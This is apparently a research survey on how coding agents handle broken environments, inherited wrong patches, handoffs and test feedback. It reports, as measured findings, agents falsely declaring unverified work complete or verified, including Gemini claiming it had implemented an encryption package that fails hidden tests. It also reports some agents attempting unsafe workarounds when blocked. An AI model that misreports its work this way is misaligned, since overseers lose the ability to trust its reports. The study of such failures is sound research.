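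An agent that can't test properly should still save a working patch, but it should also disclose the problem. Across the eight models, agents marked their work as unverified in 78.8% of runs when the sandbox disappeared after an edit, in 37.3% with a damaged Python installation, and in only 12.1% with unreadable tests. The other 87.9% of runs with unreadable tests didn't necessarily involve false claims, because some reached the step limit, and an agent that wrote and ran a good test may have had grounds to call its patch verified. Chen and colleagues checked very few claims of verification. Of 5,674 across the faulted and clean runs, they found 37 supported and 17 contradicted, and left the rest unresolved.

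Agents did worst when the reported bug was already absent. They left the code unchanged and reported the mismatch in only 10.7% of those runs. Unnecessary edits can break working code. In the separate test with Qwen3-Coder 30B, the starting code was correct, but the final code failed the hidden tests in 16 of 102 runs.

### A tool for asking for help

The extra tool ends the run and sends a human a ticket that describes the obstacle, the evidence, the fixes the agent tried and the help it needs. According to its instructions, the tool is for lasting problems that the agent can't resolve from inside the sandbox.

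With the tool, the share of runs that exhausted the budget under persistent barriers fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the mean number of calls agents made after they had sufficient evidence fell from 38.9 to 17.5. Agents gathered that evidence no sooner than before, so the change was in what they did afterward. Because agents received the tool and the instructions together, it isn't clear which mattered more. An instruction to stop and mark the work as unverified might have produced much of the effect with only the basic tools.

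Kimi K2.5 benefited most. It reached the limit in 13.8% of runs with the tool, down from 87.1% without it, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 90.4% to 25.8%. Qwen3-Coder 30B asked for help in only 19.7% of runs. In most of the rest, it declared the task complete without verifying it, as it had without the tool. Some agents attempted unsafe workarounds after the evidence was sufficient, in 3.9% of runs without the tool and 0.7% with it.

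Even agents that used the help tool could be slow to use it. In one task, Gemini 3.5 Flash was asked to repair sqlparse, a library for reading database queries, but it couldn't change the source files. With the basic tools, it had enough evidence that it was blocked by step 13, but it made 67 more calls before its budget ran out. With the help tool, it had that evidence by step 12 but didn't send a ticket until step 43.

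Making it easier to stop also led some agents to stop when they should have retried. GPT-5.6 Terra's repair success under temporary faults fell from 143 of 204 runs (70.1%) to 130 (63.7%). In nine of those runs, it asked for help after a sandbox error that was about to clear and submitted an empty patch. These premature requests explain only part of the loss, because Terra would have solved about six of the nine tasks at its usual success rate. Ordinary variation between runs probably accounts for much of the rest, since five of the 13 lost successes were under the Git fault, where there were no premature requests.

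Terra asked for help in 9 of the 15 runs where the first error came from the file-editing tool, and in none of the 87 where it came from the command line. Across Terra and Kimi K2.5, 14 runs continued after a first error from the editor. All 14 produced a patch, and eight passed the hidden tests. Ten of the 14 never used the editor again and made their changes from the command line, so an agent can recover from this kind of error without retrying the failed action.

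GPT-5.6 Terra, the judge, rated 74.1% of the agents' help tickets as containing enough information for the recipient to begin work. Nearly all named the obstacle and the help required, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already changed or tested. Terra rated its own tickets highest, at 92.1%. It didn't see which model had written each ticket, but it may have favoured a familiar style, and nobody has compared its ratings with human ones.

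Agents may need help with the task description as well as the environment. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found that leading coding agents do well with complete instructions but badly with incomplete or ambiguous ones.

### Reminders from the harness

Since Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the help tool, Chen and colleagues added a monitor to its harness. The monitor checks for a pattern of errors affecting the same file, such as a refused edit, evidence that another account owns the file, and a refused change of permissions. When it finds one, it adds a reminder that collects this evidence and prompts the agent to consider what it can still do. It also supplies a partly completed ticket, and the agent decides whether to send it.

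This experiment measured what happened after the agent asked for help. A script repaired the environment, and the agent resumed with its saved patch, its history and the rest of its 80 steps. Each of the five barriers had 102 tasks, and the help tool was available in every run.

| Fault | Asked for help, no monitor | Asked for help, monitor | Solved, no monitor | Solved, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
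| Source can't be changed | 4 | 79 | 2 | 43 |
| Source can't be read | 12 | 51 | 4 | 26 |
| Read-only file system | 2 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| No space to write | 3 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Sandbox lost early | 62 | 59 | 32 | 26 |
| All 510 runs | 83 | 217 | 39 | 111 |

With the monitor, overall success rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. No run succeeded before the script had repaired the environment. Among the runs that asked for help, 47% succeeded without the monitor (39 of 83) and 51% with it (111 of 217), so the monitor helped almost entirely by getting the agent to ask more often. Both rates are about the same as this model's success on clean tasks, so the earlier obstacle seems to have done little lasting harm once the environment worked again.

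The benefit depends on whoever receives the ticket responding quickly and successfully, which the script guaranteed. The gain came only from the file faults. The monitor sends no reminder for a lost sandbox, so the drop from 32 successes to 26 with that fault is probably due to chance. Even with the monitor, the agent never asked for help in 57% of runs.

On clean tasks, success was 50.3% without the monitor and 49.0% with it. This result didn't meet the standard Chen and colleagues had set in advance for showing that the monitor did no harm, because the sample was too small to rule out a loss of several points. But the monitor sent no reminders during the clean runs, so it couldn't have caused the difference.

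The same experiment casts doubt on whether a missing package that the agent can't install is a persistent barrier. Qwen3-Coder 30B never asked for help when faced with this fault, yet without reminders it solved 46 of the 90 tasks with a known outcome. An agent can often write a correct fix without being able to import every package, and the hidden tests run in a working environment. The fault would fit better among those that block testing. It makes up only 6% of the persistent-barrier runs in the main experiment, so reclassifying it would barely change the averages.

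### Upgrades that break the code

A dependency (a package that a project relies on) can also break the project when it is present but has changed. In that case the agent can make the repair itself. Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Update from Hell* with 203 real upgrades from public repositories. The agent starts with working code and has to upgrade a dependency, find what no longer works and adapt the code. Unlike the faults that Chen and colleagues planted, the damage results from the agent's own action.

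In one task, a JavaScript project moves from version 8 to version 10 of a package that finds files by name. The old code calls `glob.sync`. In version 10 the function is named `globSync`, and the project has to import it differently. Neither change appears in the instruction.

To make sure that the upgrade causes the failure, Luo and colleagues test four combinations. Let *b* be the original repository, *m* the upgrade, *c* the developer's repair and *t* the hidden tests. The function *Ω* records whether the code builds and passes:

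$$\Omega(b)=\text{pass}\qquad \Omega(b+m+t)=\text{fail}\qquad \Omega(b+m+c+t)=\text{pass}\qquad \Omega(b+c+t)=\text{fail}$$

The last condition excludes tasks that the developer's repair would solve without the upgrade.

GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI did best, solving 100 of 203 tasks (49.3%). In the same harness, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 43.3% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 28.1%. Each agent attempted each task once, and the 95% confidence interval for the best result runs from 42.5% to 56.1%. As in SyncBench, there is no clean run to compare against, so we can't calculate a drop in success rate.

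As in SWE-Touch, agents often adapted some of the affected files and missed others. Luo and colleagues then gave the two best agents written guidance to consult the migration documentation, search the whole repository for affected code and test the result. With this guidance, GPT-5.5 solved about 15 more tasks in Copilot CLI and about six more in OpenAI's Codex. The gain in Copilot CLI is promising, but the smaller one in Codex could easily be chance.

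## SWE-Residual: wrong patches handed over as finished

In SWE-Residual, an agent starts from another agent's attempt at the same task. The earlier agent submitted its work as complete, but the work fails the hidden tests. The new agent doesn't know this. It receives the original request, with no mention of the earlier attempt, and a workspace that already contains most of a solution.

### Making the starting states

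Li and colleagues took their tasks from DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench and produced the starting states in four steps:

1. Three agents, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-3.8-27B and GLM-5.3, attempted each task from a clean start, with up to eight hours per run.
2. Automatic rules kept the runs in which the agent made real changes, declared the task complete and failed the hidden tests. The rules removed duplicates and runs that ended in a technical failure.
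3. Two people independently reviewed each candidate. They kept it if the agent had made a coherent attempt at the request and if the hidden tests agreed with the request.
4. The researchers rebuilt each state and ran the hidden tests again to confirm that it still failed.

The review passed 207 candidates, and 198 remained after the last step. Of those 198, 165 come from 90 DeepSWE tasks and 33 from 21 Terminal-Bench tasks.

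On DeepSWE, the earlier agent's work appears as uncommitted changes. The new agent can list them with Git or discard them and start again. Any tests and notes the earlier agent wrote in the repository remain. On Terminal-Bench, the inherited state can also include installed software and running programs.

Most of this work looks finished. The median DeepSWE state adds 1,164 lines, whereas the edits planted in SWE-Touch averaged seven. The median pass rate on the hidden tests is 98.4%, and in 53.3% of the states only one to three tests fail. Some of the hidden tests check existing behaviour and pass before any work begins, so the pass rate isn't a measure of how much of the work is done.

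### Five agents on two sets of tasks

All five agents did much worse from inherited work than from a clean start on the same tasks. The drops are in percentage points.

| Agent | DeepSWE, clean | DeepSWE, inherited | Drop | Terminal-Bench, clean | Terminal-Bench, inherited | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 52.2 | 47.6% | 14.3% | 33.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 53.5 | 38.1% | 14.3% | 23.8 |
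| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 32.0 | 71.4% | 36.5% | 34.9 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 44.8 | 42.9% | 20.6% | 22.2 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 20.6 | 33.3% | 12.7% | 20.6 |

The drops in SWE-Residual average 40.6 points on DeepSWE and 27.0 on Terminal-Bench, compared with 7.7 in SWE-Touch and 18.8 in SWE-Shift. They don't depend on which model did the earlier work. When Li and colleagues grouped the states by that model, every agent lost at least 19 points in every group.

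Each agent made one clean attempt per task and one attempt from each inherited state. With only 21 Terminal-Bench tasks, one clean success counts for 4.8 points, so the differences between the agents' drops on that benchmark could easily be due to chance.

On DeepSWE, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash rank first and second from a clean start, but third and fourth from inherited work. Some of this change may be noise, since only six of 90 tasks separate the top three clean scores. The reversal between GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash is more convincing. GLM leads Qwen by 17.8 points from a clean start and trails it by 15.2 from inherited work, and each gap is more than twice its approximate standard error.

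Qwen did not overtake GLM mainly by holding on to tasks it could already solve. For three of the agents, Li and colleagues report how often inherited work led to failure on tasks that the agent had solved from a clean start. Combined with the overall scores, those figures also give the success rate on the tasks that the agent had failed:

| Agent (DeepSWE) | Retention | Success on tasks it had failed from a clean start |
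|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 24.6% | about 8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 21.0% | about 3% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 36.6% | about 24% |

About 11 points of Qwen's 15.2-point lead over GLM come from tasks that Qwen had failed. The earlier agent's work may have helped Qwen with tasks too hard for it alone, or Qwen's results may just vary more between runs. A second set of clean runs would help settle this.

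### Acceptance bias

Li and colleagues attribute the failures to what they call acceptance bias, in which the agent works out what is left to do from the inherited work without checking that work against the request. They looked for signs of this in the DeepSWE runs that ended with a submission.

| Agent | Failed runs that end with the same tests failing | Initially failing tests passed from a clean start | Initially failing tests passed from inherited work | Inherited lines kept in failed runs |
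|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.9% | 87.3% | 23.4% | 95.7% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 76.8% | 88.4% | 27.5% | 97.2% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 88.2% | 77.6% | 14.4% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 58.9% | 84.1% | 47.7% | 91.1% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 72.0% | 72.8% | 39.1% | 86.4% |

In 58.9% to 88.2% of failed runs, exactly the same hidden tests fail at the end as at the start. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the states have very few failing tests. If only one test fails at the start and the agent breaks nothing else, a failed run must end with that same test failing, however hard the agent tried.

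The comparison with clean runs is much stronger evidence. When the agents start clean, they pass 72.8% to 88.4% of the tests that the inherited code fails, so they can usually write code that passes these tests. When they start from the inherited code, which is nearly finished, they pass only 14.4% to 47.7% of them.

Failed runs keep 86.4% to 98.6% of the lines the earlier agent wrote. Keeping most of them is sensible when the code passes nearly every test, so the high figures alone aren't evidence of a mistake. For Gemini, Qwen and GLM, the success rate was 14.0 to 22.7 percentage points lower in runs that kept more than the agent's median than in runs that kept less. Some of that difference is probably unavoidable, since an agent can't repair faulty lines without changing them.

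The agents inspected the inherited changes in every run but never discarded them and started over, even though every agent was more likely to succeed from a clean start.

The earlier agent's choice of files also seems to limit where the next agent works. Li and colleagues identified files that the reference solution changes but the earlier agent did not. Agents changed at least one of these files in 40.5% to 47.9% of their clean runs, but in only 6.7% to 15.0% of their runs from inherited work. They opened these files in 37.6% to 64.0% of the inherited runs, so they hadn't simply overlooked them. Changing these files isn't always necessary, since the earlier agent may have put the same feature somewhere else, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference when the inherited runs fail so often.

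Four of the five agents submitted after fewer steps than in their clean runs, with median ratios between 0.56 and 0.84. The fifth, GPT-6-Sol, took about the same number. Reading the earlier work therefore doesn't appear to have caused failures by using up the agents' budget.

### A package that passed its visible tests

One DeepSWE task, one-dump, requires an encryption package. The version Gemini-3.8-Flash inherited fails 11 hidden tests. The model inspected the earlier changes, ran the package's visible tests, which all passed, and submitted after 43 steps without editing any files. It wrote in its final message, "I have implemented the requested encryption package."

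The same model passed all 11 tests from a clean start. In that run it changed `encryption/encryption.go`, as the reference solution does. The earlier agent had never changed this file, and Gemini did not change it after taking over. Qwen-3.8-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash also left the same 11 tests failing.

Running the visible tests was reasonable, but those tests could not reveal this fault. If the earlier agent wrote or adapted some of them, they may reflect the same misreading of the request as its code. To find the fault, Gemini would have had to reread the request and test each requirement itself.

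### GPT-6-Sol: more noticing, failed repairs

Li and colleagues examined 30 failed runs from each of four agents. GPT-6-Sol named the defect and tried to repair it in 11 of its runs, while Gemini, Qwen and GLM each did so in at most two. GPT-6-Sol's failed runs also repaired 20.1% of the initially failing tests, compared with 10.4% to 13.7% for the other three.

In 19 of the 30 failed runs that Li and colleagues sampled, GPT-6-Sol did not name the defect and try to repair it. The sample therefore doesn't support their conclusion that its failures come more often from failed repairs than from accepting faulty work. GPT-6-Sol seems to notice defects more often than the others, but still misses them in most of the runs it fails. It probably notices them in more than 11 of every 30 runs overall, since the sample leaves out the runs in which it succeeded.

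### Hard tasks, wrong work and deference

From a clean start, the five agents solved between 51.1% and 72.2% of the same tasks on DeepSWE, with the same hidden tests. This largely removes the concern that the tasks are unusually hard or the tests unfair, which arises because every starting state comes from a task that an earlier agent failed. Li and colleagues also selected the states before testing the five agents, so they can't have picked tasks on which these agents happened to do well from a clean start.

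SWE-Residual includes only states in which the earlier agent's work is wrong, which limits how far the result generalises. In ordinary use, agents would also take over correct work, which they should accept, so the average harm would be smaller. The errors in SWE-Residual also survived the earlier agent's own checks, so they are probably harder to spot than a typical bug.

A related experiment helps separate the effect of inheriting wrong code from the effect of inheriting any agent-written code. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out three maintenance tasks in a row on the same repository, each in a new session. The agents attempted the second and third tasks both from their own earlier changes and from the developers' versions of those changes.

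When an agent's earlier code passed all the tests for the earlier tasks, building on it did no measurable harm. When the earlier code failed some of those tests, the agent's solve rate on the new task was 7.6 points lower than when it started from the developers' code. Only 1.9% of those runs ended with every test passing, although nobody had asked the agents to repair the earlier work. In one case, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote faulty code for the first task, reused the same logic in the second and failed again. It solved the second task when it started from the developers' code. These results suggest that the losses in SWE-Residual come from errors in the inherited code, not from the fact that an agent wrote it.

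As in SWE-Touch, deference is harder to rule out, because an agent may assume the uncommitted changes are the user's own work. Li and colleagues did not test a prompt warning that the existing work may be wrong. Such a warning would help show whether agents are reluctant to interfere or fail to check.

### Notes and history from the previous agent

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, did warn agents in the prompt that the task might already be solved, partly solved or wrongly solved, but they studied interrupted work. They stopped Qwen3.6-27B at up to three points in each of 75 SWE-bench Verified tasks: after its first code edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This produced 181 starting states. A second agent took over with the repository alone, the full record of the earlier run, a written summary, or notes under fixed headings.

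| Second agent | Repository only | Full record | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

Information about the earlier run reduced the median number of actions and tool results by 20% to 59%, but it raised success less reliably. The full record raised the success rate for all three agents, while Qwen's and Gemma's gains from either kind of notes could be due to chance.

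Most of the improvement came from Devstral breaking less of the work that already passed the hidden tests. The interrupted work passed them in 61 of the 181 states. Devstral preserved that success in 47 of the 61 when it had only the repository, and in 60 when it also had a summary. That difference accounts for 13 of the 17 extra successes that the summary gave it overall.

In the 110 states where the task was unsolved and existing behaviour still worked, agents given only the repository succeeded 13.6% to 23.6% of the time, despite the warning. KC and Budathoki did not run these agents from a clean start, so it isn't clear how much of the low success rate is due to the inherited edits.

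Whether history helps seems to depend on which agent is stronger. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a weaker and a stronger model partway through SWE-bench Verified tasks, pairing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol. The first model's edits always stayed in place, while the amount of history varied. The table gives success rates averaged over seven switching points. The rates for a single model differ between columns because each column covers only the tasks where a switch took place.

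| | Claude, weaker to stronger | GPT, weaker to stronger | Claude, stronger to weaker | GPT, stronger to weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7% | 58.7% | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 85.8% |
| Switch with full history | 69.2% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Switch with first model's summary | 71.8% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Switch with no history | 72.4% | 79.7% | 60.9% | 75.4% |

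The stronger models did 3.1 and 12.2 points better without the weaker model's history, while the weaker models did 4.7 and 5.6 points worse without the stronger model's history. None of these differences is plausibly due to chance. This pattern may explain why Devstral, the weakest of KC and Budathoki's three agents, gained most from the full record, and why the models in Recovery-Bench did worse when given a much weaker model's history.

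Even with no history, the stronger models' solve rates were 6.8 and 4.0 points lower than when they worked alone, most likely because of the leftover edits. These losses are far smaller than those in SWE-Residual, but here the first model stopped partway through, its work was not necessarily wrong, and a short message told the second model that another agent had already worked on the task.

Starting again can be better than continuing. For the Claude pair, Ganz and colleagues calculated that discarding the weaker model's work and restarting with the stronger one would solve 79.2% of the tasks at $0.90 each, including the cost of the discarded work. Continuing with the full history solved 69.2% at $1.61 each, partly because the stronger model had to process the long history at every step.

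### Changing code that is already right

An agent that distrusted all inherited work would make the opposite mistake and change code that is already right. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) measured this with FixedBench, a benchmark of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks in which the correct fix is already in place. The agent should leave the program alone, though it may add tests or documentation. Across five models, agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of the tasks.

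Gloaguen and colleagues also gave two of the models 150 tasks in which GPT-5 nano had left a wrong patch, so leaving the program unchanged was an error. The table shows how often each model made this error, first when given only the issue, and then when also told to reproduce the bug and either fix it or, if it was absent, report that and change nothing.

| Existing code and prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 left it alone | GPT-5.4 mini left it alone |
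|---|---|---|
| Correct fix, issue only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Correct fix, added instruction | 80.5% | 88.5% |
| Wrong patch, issue only | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Wrong patch, added instruction | 81.3% | 93.6% |

Both models left wrong code alone at least as often as correct code. The two sets of tasks differ, so small differences in these rates mean little, but the models' decision to edit doesn't seem to have depended much on whether the code worked. The added instruction made both models less likely to edit in either case, so they made fewer unnecessary changes but left more bugs in place.

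With the wrong patch in place and only the issue as a prompt, the two models solved 8.7% and 5.3% of the tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues report that the models solved 27.3% and 24.4% of the same tasks without the patch. The rates without the patch are surprisingly low for models that solved 72.0% and 60.8% of the main sample, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The finding that agents usually left the wrong patch alone doesn't depend on the size of the drop.

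Agents sometimes edit code even after recognising that the bug is already fixed. When the instructions told Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce the bug and then fix it, it recognised in 79.5% of runs that the bug was already fixed, but left the code unchanged in only 65.5% of runs. When the instructions also allowed it to change nothing, it recognised the fix about as often (81.0%) and left the code unchanged in 80.5% of runs. Some unnecessary edits therefore seem to come from the agent's view of what counts as completing the task, not from a failure to understand the code.

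### Wrong patches in an agent's own history

In SWE-Residual and FixedBench, the agent finds the wrong patch in the repository, but its conversation has no record of writing it. Another way to test recovery would be to write the patch into the agent's conversation, as if it had just made the edit, and let it continue. Experiments of this kind are rare, and no published experiment appears to plant a known wrong patch in a coding agent's history and then measure whether the agent repairs it.

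The full-history condition in *The Handoff Tax* comes closest to this case. The second model received the first model's reasoning, commands and results as its own earlier messages, and was not told that another model had produced them. In a separate comparison, Ganz and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.7 that the earlier work came from a different model. It succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% without the notice, so mistaking the work for its own was probably not the main problem. However, the researchers did not select histories that contained wrong patches, so many of the runs had no particular error to repair.

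Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, placed patches in a model's previous turn but asked the model to rate them, not repair them. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, this probability was 0.99 if the patch appeared in a new conversation, but 0.92 if GPT-5 had written it in the previous turn. In the second case, GPT-5 gave higher ratings to the wrong patches in particular.

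The leniency mostly disappeared when a different model had written the patch. Claude Sonnet 4 still scored 0.99 when Khullar and colleagues inserted GPT-5's patches into its previous turn. If the same holds for repair, a test that plants another model's patch in an agent's history would underestimate how readily the agent accepts its own mistakes.

*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) used real mistakes instead of planted ones. It describes replaying an agent's failed run to the point just before submission, correcting a false claim in the agent's reasoning, and asking for a revised patch. Because the researchers supply the correction, this tests whether the agent can use it, not whether the agent would have found the error alone.

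Outside coding, *PivotOPD* (2026) used a design that would suit this question. It replayed runs in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, up to and including a decisive mistake, and then let the model continue. The original model recovered in 8.3% of 576 replays, while a version trained to recover from such mistakes did so in 72.7%. A coding version would have to restore the repository as well as the conversation. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) gives a reason in its title to keep the two consistent, which is that removing a mistake from the agent's history does harm while the mistake's effects remain.

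## How test results and reviews affect the repair of a wrong patch

In SWE-Residual, an agent submitted a faulty encryption package that had passed all its visible tests. A test leads to a repair only if it exercises the fault and its output reaches the agent. The agent must then work out the cause and write a correct edit. Several experiments that partly separate these steps suggest that agents' own tests often miss the fault, and that many patches stay wrong even when the agent receives accurate feedback.

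### Repairing code without running it

If agents depend heavily on test results, they should do much worse when they can't run code. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three agents the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with and without the ability to run code. In the restricted condition, the prompt prohibited running tests or project scripts, and the project's dependencies were missing.

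| Agent | No execution | Unrestricted | Solved only without execution | Solved only with execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 65.5% | 11 | 15 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 73.5% | 74.0% | 5 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 10.0% | 10.0% | 8 | 8 |

For Claude Code and Codex, access to execution raised success by an average of 1.25 points. Only that access changed, so the evidence is causal, but the estimate is imprecise. With 400 pairs of runs, a rough 95% interval goes from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 4.

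Claude Code sometimes ignored the instruction and obtained about 0.4 usable test results per task, compared with about five when unrestricted. Lin and colleagues therefore blocked the test commands and repeated the restricted condition on 100 of the tasks. Claude Code solved 63 of them, compared with 67 when it could run anything.

The difference was small partly because the agents often had nothing to recover from. Claude Code and Codex made only one edit in 54% to 66% of tasks, with or without execution. Similarly, one model in ImpasseBench solved almost as many tasks when it couldn't read the tests. Lin and colleagues started every run from the original repository. A more direct experiment on recovery would plant the same bug in two sets of runs and let the agent run tests in only one set.

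They also don't report how often a failing test led to a correct revision. Claude Code changed its code after a test run in 67.5% of tasks, OpenCode in 45.6% and Codex in 31.0%. The three agents together solved 29 tasks only with execution and 24 only without it, a net gain of five in 600 pairs. Some revisions may have repaired wrong patches in tasks that the agent also solved without execution. But if revising after a test usually made the difference between failure and success, the agents should have solved far fewer tasks without execution.

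### Tests that miss the fault

When Claude Code and Codex failed a task in both conditions, at least one of their own test runs had usually passed. Among the failures in which the agent ran tests after editing, this happened in 81.2% of cases for Claude Code and 100% for Codex. The Claude Code figure is uncertain because Lin and colleagues base it on 84 failed tasks, while their other results imply only 58. OpenCode's own tests passed in only 11.1% of such cases, so it usually had a warning but still couldn't produce a working patch.

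These percentages are only correlational, and a passing test may have had nothing to do with the fault. But they help explain why the number of tests didn't distinguish successful runs from failed ones in SWE-Touch.

An agent's tests can miss a fault because they rest on the same misunderstanding as its patch. Suppose a function fails only when it receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this may repair the function for other lists, write a test with a non-empty list, and see it pass. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, tried to prevent this by separating the two jobs:

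1. A test agent reads the issue and the original code and writes a test, without seeing any patch.
2. The harness accepts the test only if it fails on the original code.
3. A repair agent writes a patch, and the harness runs the test on it.
4. If the test fails, the repair agent sees the output and can revise its patch up to five times. It can't change the test. Once the test passes, the harness submits the patch.

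Tao and colleagues changed only the source of the tests given to a repair agent running Qwen-3.5-35B. The middle column shows how often the test agent produced a valid test, meaning one that fails on the original code and passes on the human fix. Success rates are averages of three repair runs on SWE-bench Verified.

| Source of the test | Valid tests | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% |
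| Qwen-3.5-35B | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's own tests for the bug | – | 69.4% |

Test quality therefore has a causal effect on repair. Tests from the untrained Qwen model lowered success by 3.9 points, which means they led the repair agent to replace some correct patches with wrong ones. The test output was accurate, but the tests often expected the wrong behaviour. This is close to an experiment with falsified test results, although the errors came from the test agent, not the researchers.

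The gains over the condition with no test are harder to attribute to the feedback alone, because the agent also had up to five more chances to revise its patch. But the extra chances can't explain all of the gains, because the agent also had them when the tests were bad.

The benchmark's own tests give the best estimate of how often an agent can repair a wrong patch when a test exercises the fault. The Qwen agent's first patch was wrong in 38.8% of tasks. Feedback from these tests raised its success rate by 8.2 percentage points, so it repaired about 21% of its wrong patches. GPT-5.6 Sol, in the repair role, repaired about 44% of its wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified and 31% on SWE-Bench Pro. Most wrong patches stayed wrong in all three cases, even though the agents had up to five attempts and output from some of the tests used to score them.

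When GPT-5.6 Sol worked with tests the same model had written separately, its success rate rose from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. Tao and colleagues suggest that one focused test covers too little of a Pro task. Pro tasks have an average of 14.4 tests for the requested change, compared with 3.0 for Verified tasks.

### What the test output tells the agent

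A test can run the faulty code and still give the agent little information for repairing it. The repair agent in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) has a tool that runs the tests on its intermediate edits. If the tests pass, the tool returns a short confirmation. If they fail, it returns details such as the failed check or a stack trace, which lists the function calls that led to the error.

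Many test runs neither pass nor fail because they end in an environment error, such as a missing package. In Lin and colleagues' analysis, 15% to 34% of Claude Code's and Codex's test runs after the first edit ended in such an error, while 11% to 18% reported a failing test. Codex had two to three times as many environment errors as test failures.

Long test output can also do harm. OpenCode's model has a context of only about 65,000 tokens. When the prompt gave it a budget of one test run, it solved 15.5% of tasks and submitted a patch in 75% of runs. With no limit, it solved 10.0% and submitted a patch in 53% of runs. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to test output crowding other material out of the context. They didn't measure this effect separately, and the budget could also have encouraged the model to edit sooner.

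An earlier benchmark, *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), compared six kinds of feedback more directly by giving five models faulty Python code along with one of the six. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now old and had no tools for exploring or running the code.

| Feedback | Repaired |
|---|---|
| Tests, compiler, expert review and bare message together | 63.6% |
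| Expert review, written by a model that saw the correct code | 62.9% |
| Test results | 57.9% |
| Bare message that the code is wrong | 53.1% |
| Compiler feedback (warnings from a code checker) | 49.2% |
| Review by a model that did not see the correct code | 48.8% |

Test results improved repair by only 4.8 points over a message that told the model to fix the code. Even that bare message indicates that the existing code is wrong, which the agents in SWE-Residual were not told. Every model in FeedbackEval was given this information from the start, so the benchmark measures repair but not detection of errors. The review written without the correct code did worse than the bare message, probably because some of its advice was wrong.

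In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the experiment. Test results again did best in Python, beating the bare message by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 4.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then had a model plant logic errors in 50 Java programs, where the bare message did slightly better than test results, though the difference was not significant.

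The Java tests may explain this. Lalonde and colleagues had converted them from simple scripts, and most of their checks report only that some condition was false, which adds little information beyond the fact that the code is wrong. However, the experiment used 50 programs, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) tried to isolate which part of feedback helps small code models by comparing real feedback with placebo messages. Recovery depended on facts from running the program. Showing a model its own failing code again gave it no new information, and the model's own criticism of the code did not produce the benefit either.

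### Reviews written with the answer in view

A reviewer can tell the agent what is wrong with a patch even when there is no test. In *OmniCode*, Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026) built a task of this kind from real issues. Most of the wrong patches came from failed attempts by weaker models. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrong patch and the correct one, and had it write a review with instructions for repairing the wrong one. After checking a sample, they judged that the reviews were informative but did not give away the whole solution. The agent then received the issue, the wrong patch and the review.

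| Model in SWE-agent | Python (164 tasks) | Java (79) | C++ (44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.9% | 20.3% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.2% | 44.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30.5% | 26.6% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.9% | 31.6% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.7% | 15.2% | 4.5% |

Claude scored low in Java and C++ partly because it often reached the $2-per-task spending limit before producing a patch.

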